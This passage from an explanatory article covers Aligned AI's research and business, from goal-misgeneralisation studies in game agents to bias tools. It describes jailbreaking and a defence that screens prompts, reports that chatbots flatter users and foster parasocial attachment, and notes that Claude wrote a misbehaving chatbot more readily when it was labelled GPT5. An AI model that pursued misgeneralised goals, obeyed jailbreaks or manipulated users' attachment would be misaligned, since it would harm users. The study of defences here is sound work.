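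A detector for unusual images did better, but no better than calling the expert at random times. To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to call the expert. A program given the game images called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present, and never when it was absent. One given only the agent's internal representation of the images called more often without a coin than with one, apparently because it was responding to ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin. If so, no method that relies on that state could detect when "get the coin" and "go right" require different actions. A method would have to use the images to do so, as ACE does.

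*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) changes how the training levels are chosen. Suppose a mouse's cheese is in the corner of the maze in 999 levels out of 1,000. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.1 per cent of the possible reward, so training that stops slightly short of perfection may never correct it. The paper's method adds an adversary that looks for levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can move the cheese away from the corner.

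They prove that an ideal version of this training prevents goal misgeneralisation in any level the adversary can produce. In grid mazes, existing approximations of it were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes failed. The method needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, while ACE was designed to work without one. It would suit developers who can recognise success in any situation but can't think of every situation to train on.

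Predicting which goal an agent will learn would also help. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, training some to find one object and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. A simple model of how agents come to value colours and shapes predicted much of this from the training history alone.

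In these mazes, agents usually followed shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar test, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

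## Turning the research into a company

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman set up Aligned AI, which they announced in February 2022, to sell methods such as ACE as well as publish results about them. They wanted alignment methods to be in ordinary commercial use before anyone built artificial general intelligence, an AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

### The case for selling alignment

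Gorman explained the idea for the company in its public question session that March. While she and Armstrong were doing research together, she sometimes asked him how alignment methods would get into the systems people were building. He would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar laboratories would build them in. She would then ask, "But what about everybody else?" They started the company in response to that question.

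The founders' reasoning had five steps.

1. Many organisations may end up building or using dangerous AI, including some with no safety researchers.
2. Alignment methods therefore have to be in wide use before very powerful AI arrives, so inventing them isn't enough.
3. Most firms will adopt a method early only if it improves the products they already have.
4. Value extrapolation does this because, as Armstrong wrote in the announcement, it "scales down as well as up". Firms want software that doesn't misbehave as soon as conditions change, and that becomes cautious or asks for guidance when its instructions are ambiguous.
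5. Selling the method as a service for limited systems would spread it, and a business could attract talented people who might otherwise take well-paid jobs elsewhere and donate part of their salaries.

The household assistant illustrates the founders' idea. A firm selling such assistants would want them to ask before treating a new cake substitute as cake, because wrong orders lead to complaints and refunds. A much more powerful AI would need the same ability for more serious reasons.

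One participant in the question session asked why firms would buy the planned product if governments didn't require it. Gorman compared it to the design software that engineers use for bridges and skyscrapers. Engineers would want that software even without regulation, because they don't want their structures to collapse. Unsafe AI also costs firms money in public relations and legal settlements.

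The comparison works best when the failure hurts the firm itself. A video site may make more money by recommending things that people keep watching and later regret, so it has little reason to pay for a better understanding of what its viewers want. Another reader asked whose way of extending values the company would use, since people do it differently. The reply was that the company aimed for a method acceptable to one given person and would then generalise. However, the customer for a commercial product is usually the firm, not the person using its software.

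### What readers doubted

Several readers of the announcement welcomed it but questioned particular steps. One thought the technical approach was promising, but was slightly worried that immediate deployment problems would distract the company from the problems specific to very powerful AI. Research companies commonly face this difficulty, because a customer with a faulty image filter wants it repaired soon and has no reason to pay for a theory of how to extend human rights to unfamiliar kinds of beings.

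Another reader doubted that firms would buy alignment separately, because every outside supplier means another contract and another party with access to a firm's algorithms. A firm that already pays for help with bias or privacy might accept alignment from the same supplier, but not look for one that sells only alignment. The reader recommended a wider package of "trustworthy AI services" and staff who were good at sales. Someone else suggested a partnership with an established provider. The founders agreed with the advice.

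The reader who had marked the announcement down for naming no new result said they would have supported a company that had only good ideas and a reason to turn them into a business. Someone else asked which AIs the company could already align, and what it would charge for a language model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Armstrong told them to contact Gorman on LinkedIn. This may have been a routine sales referral, but readers still had no example of something a customer could buy.

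It was also unclear how much work on superhuman AI could help with ordinary software. A supporter pointed out that aligning an autonomous superhuman AI seems to require something like a full human utility function, which few firms need. The supporter added that the work on extending concepts might still be useful to them, and the company's tests on pictures and a video game are consistent with this. Applying commercial work to superhuman AI is harder. Armstrong wanted a solid theory before trusting the method with a powerful AI, so firms could adopt a version that works well on photographs and still have nothing they could safely use on a much more capable system.

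### Registration, money and the patent

Aligned AI Limited was incorporated on 13 December 2021, two months before the announcement, according to *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)* at Companies House, Britain's official company register. Its registered office was in Thame, near Oxford, and its stated business was software publishing and development. It is an ordinary private limited company. British law has no separate category for a "benefit corporation", the EA Forum's term, so the company's public purpose depends on what its owners have committed themselves to.

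Armstrong became chief technology officer, though Daniel Filan introduced him on AXRP as the "head boffin". Oliver Daniels-Koch joined him and Gorman for the question session in March 2022, when the company was looking for a principal machine learning engineer and other senior staff. *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, an undated profile from the university's entrepreneurship centre, EnSpire Oxford, also mentions Sophia Metz, who had previously founded the company Meltdown.

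The money came from the founders themselves and from angel investors, individuals who invest in young companies. In September 2023, Kahn (2023) reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* that the company had recently closed an angel round of $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million. The investors would have received about 3 per cent of the company. A valuation based on such a small share shows that a few people were optimistic, but it is weak evidence of what the business could earn. The sum would pay for a small team for a year or two.

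Gorman told Kahn that a patent for ACE was pending. EnSpire Oxford's profile lists ACE and two other methods, EquitAI and ClassifAI, as having "become IP, patents, and products for the company". That wording doesn't establish whether the ACE patent has been granted.

### Selling ACE itself

ACE is the company's only tool whose published description involves concept extrapolation. Gorman suggested using it in robots. A robot that has learned to pick up a cup in a simulator should be able to handle cups of other shapes and sizes, in other rooms and under different lighting. It should also be safe around people, whereas many industrial robots have to work inside cages.

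She also suggested content moderation. A program trained to detect abusive comments may learn to treat any mention of a minority group as abuse, because many of the abusive comments in its training data mentioned one. ACE is designed to separate two features that occur together like this. According to Kahn, it had already excelled on a test for detecting toxic language, but he gives no score and describes moderation only as a possible use.

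Kahn's main example of the need for ACE was the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed the road where there was no crossing. He attributes the crash to training data that showed pedestrians only at crossings. Above all, a self-driving car has to respond correctly the first time it meets a new situation, and the published version of ACE didn't yet offer that. In the CoinRun experiment, ACE needed images from 50 levels with the coin in new places before it found the right goal. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many, and that the company wanted to reduce the number to zero.

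### Measuring and reducing gender bias

The company also developed two tools for language models, faAIr and EquitAI. The London Futurists podcast presented them alongside ACE in an interview with Gorman. The two tools fit the advice about a wider package, since bias was already a mainstream concern.

Gorman and Armstrong, in *Measuring and removing bias in AI*, explain that faAIr compares a model's responses to sentences that differ only in gender. One of their examples is "The doctor yelled at the nurse because she was late." When they ask who was late, the model gives the nurse 85 per cent probability and the doctor 10 per cent. When they change "she" to "he", the nurse gets 5 per cent and the doctor 90 per cent. The pronoun could grammatically refer to either person in both sentences, so the difference comes from the genders the model associates with doctors and nurses.

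Some differences are legitimate, such as a model suggesting Sue as a name for a girl and James for a boy, and faAIr has to allow for them. Someone must therefore decide which differences count as bias, and that decision is another normative assumption. The founders also used faAIr to compare bias across subjects, and found more in fiction than in text about work.

EquitAI is intended to reduce the bias. To show its effect, Gorman and Armstrong compare its stories with ones by the language model GPT-3.5 that begin in the same way. In one, a professor called Julia has failed to get tenure in Aramaic languages. In GPT-3.5's version, she borrows a friend's boat, where a criminal blackmails her into helping him until the police save her. In EquitAI's version, she travels to the Middle East to study an ancient manuscript, discovers its link to a violent cult and sets out to stop the cult with the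 villagers' help. In the other story, GPT-3.5's princess looks after a baby dragon as if it were a child, while EquitAI's princess faces a giant dragon and makes friends with it.

The developers chose these two examples, so they illustrate the intended effect but don't measure it. Neither tool appears to use concept extrapolation. The developers decide in advance that gender is the feature to control, whereas concept extrapolation is supposed to help when nobody has identified the important feature. Gorman and Armstrong thought similar methods could work for race and religion, and for image generators. They also warned that users of open-source models can remove such corrections, and suggested that policymakers consider whether to require them.

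### Screening prompts

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people find ways to word requests so that the models answer anyway, which is known as jailbreaking. In 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out, Armstrong and Gorman proposed a defence in which a second language model would first check whether each request was safe to pass on.

Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tested a later version in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*. The screening model assesses each prompt several times and outputs "yes" if the prompt is dangerous or looks like an attempt at trickery. Each "yes" scores 2 and each "no" scores −1, and the system blocks any prompt with a positive total. With five assessments, two "yes" outputs are enough to block a prompt (2 × 2 − 3 = 1), but one is not (2 − 4 = −2).

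The researchers tried two screening models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five assessments per prompt and the much smaller LLaMa-3-8B with 25. The table gives the share of prompts each blocked.

| Prompts | Number | Claude | LLaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had jailbroken various advanced models in earlier research | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| Had jailbroken LLaMa in the researchers' own tests | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
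| Ordinary harmless requests | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

This is a strong result, with only one false alarm among the harmless requests. The defence also takes fairly little compute, since a small model did almost as well as a large one, and about 12 assessments with LLaMa would have worked nearly as well as 25. But the jailbreaking prompts had succeeded against models without such a screen, and someone who knew about the screen would try to get past it too. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this is difficult, because a prompt that the answering model can understand should also be clear to the screening model.

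The method doesn't use concept extrapolation. It relies on whatever idea of "dangerous" the screening model already has. When its task was to judge prompts, LLaMa could recognise and block dangerous ones that had jailbroken it when its task was to answer them. In the dispute about whether capable models already understand human values, this supports both Rohin Shah's view that they already have much of the knowledge and Armstrong's warning that they won't necessarily act on it.

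### Chaperones for chatbots

The same approach led to a tool for detecting unhealthy attachment to chatbots. In a *parasocial relationship*, one party feels a friendship that the other can't return. The term originally described bonds with people such as television presenters. In *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*, Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) proposed a second model, or chaperone, that would read a conversation as it develops. If such a bond is forming, the chaperone could end the conversation or have the chatbot's reply rephrased.

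They had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. Ten showed a parasocial relationship, ten had a chatbot that flattered the user but no parasocial relationship, and ten had neither. Claude seemed more willing to write a badly behaved chatbot if they called it GPT5 instead of Claude. After every message, Claude Opus 4.1 read the conversation so far and judged five times whether it was parasocial. The table shows how many conversations the chaperone would have blocked, depending on how many of the five judgements had to be positive to trigger a block.

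| Positive judgements needed | Parasocial | Flattering only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Requiring all five gave a perfect score and still blocked the parasocial conversations after an average of 2.2 messages. Rath and colleagues sensibly chose this rule because a false alarm interrupts a harmless conversation, while the chaperone usually catches a problem it missed a message or two later.

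The evidence is preliminary, as they acknowledge. Even if the conversations were typical of real ones, ten detections out of ten would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 70 per cent, and no false alarms in 20 would be compatible with a false alarm rate as high as about 17 per cent. The conversations probably weren't typical, because a model asked to write a parasocial conversation is likely to make the signs obvious, while real attachments may develop over months. The model that had to recognise those signs was also closely related to the one that wrote them. The study didn't test whether blocking a conversation helps the user, who might become upset or move to another chatbot.

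Cost is another obstacle. A 20-message conversation requires 100 judgements, and each involves reading the conversation up to that point. The researchers suggest using smaller models and stopping at the first negative judgement, since one prevents a block under the unanimous rule.

Like the prompt screen, the chaperone works by giving instructions to an existing model, without concept extrapolation. It also doesn't try to work out what the user prefers, which is the question Armstrong's research began with. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening may value its company or may wish he could stop, and his messages may not show which. The chaperone treats the attachment as harmful in both cases. That may be a reasonable rule for protecting children, but for adults it assumes an answer that the 2019 agenda was supposed to find.

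### Demand for the method

The best evidence of demand is Gorman's own claim, in August 2023, that the company had "more inbound sales inquiries than we can service" (Lev-Ram, 2023, *Meet Rebecca Gorman*). This is plausible because interest in AI was very high that summer, but the inquiries may not have led to sales. None of the press coverage names a paying customer or gives a revenue figure. Lev-Ram describes the product as a model with more safety guardrails that would be cheaper and quicker to deploy, so the people inquiring may have wanted safe chatbots in general rather than concept extrapolation in particular.

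Many firms can also solve the problem ACE addresses more simply, by collecting more varied data. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels was enough to correct the agent's goal. ACE is more valuable when a developer can't label examples of the new situation, but that developer may not realise there is a problem until something goes wrong.

The founders' theory also required sales to spread the method itself. The company released the prompt screen for anyone to download, but it doesn't contain the method. Free release reaches Gorman's "everybody else" more easily than a sales team could, but it brings in no licence fees, and a competitor can write similar instructions for a language model in an afternoon. Keeping ACE's workings secret made it harder to copy, but also kept other developers from using or checking it until the company's researchers published a version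 in 2025.

The company's later tools also depended on the large developers that Gorman had wanted to look beyond. The prompt screen ran on models from Anthropic and Meta, and the chaperone ran on an Anthropic model. When a small firm builds its product on such a model, most of the product's values come from the model's developer. Persuading a few large developers to adopt a method, as Armstrong had first suggested, might therefore reach more users than selling it to thousands of small firms. He had also warned in the question session that AI capabilities could increase fast enough to produce a superintelligence before the work was ready. ChatGPT appeared nine months later, and the time left to spread a method commercially began to look much shorter.

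*There should be more alignment driven startups* argues that more safety businesses would make a solution more likely, partly because most alignment researchers in a recent survey thought the field wasn't on course to succeed. One small company's record can't settle whether such businesses are a good idea, and with $730,000 in reported outside funding, this one had little chance to test the argument on a large scale. Gorman told EnSpire Oxford that Oxfordshire has fewer funders than London or Silicon Valley, and that she had sometimes slowed the company down by not taking full leadership.

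Web searches turn up no product, customer or funding round for the company from 2026. A 2024 copy of its Companies House entry lists it as active, with its 2022 accounts filed and its 2023 accounts due that September, but this is too old to show whether it was still trading in 2026. In a post of 31 August 2026, Armstrong proposed a new research programme or company to work on extending values, which suggests he thought the problem still needed a dedicated organisation.
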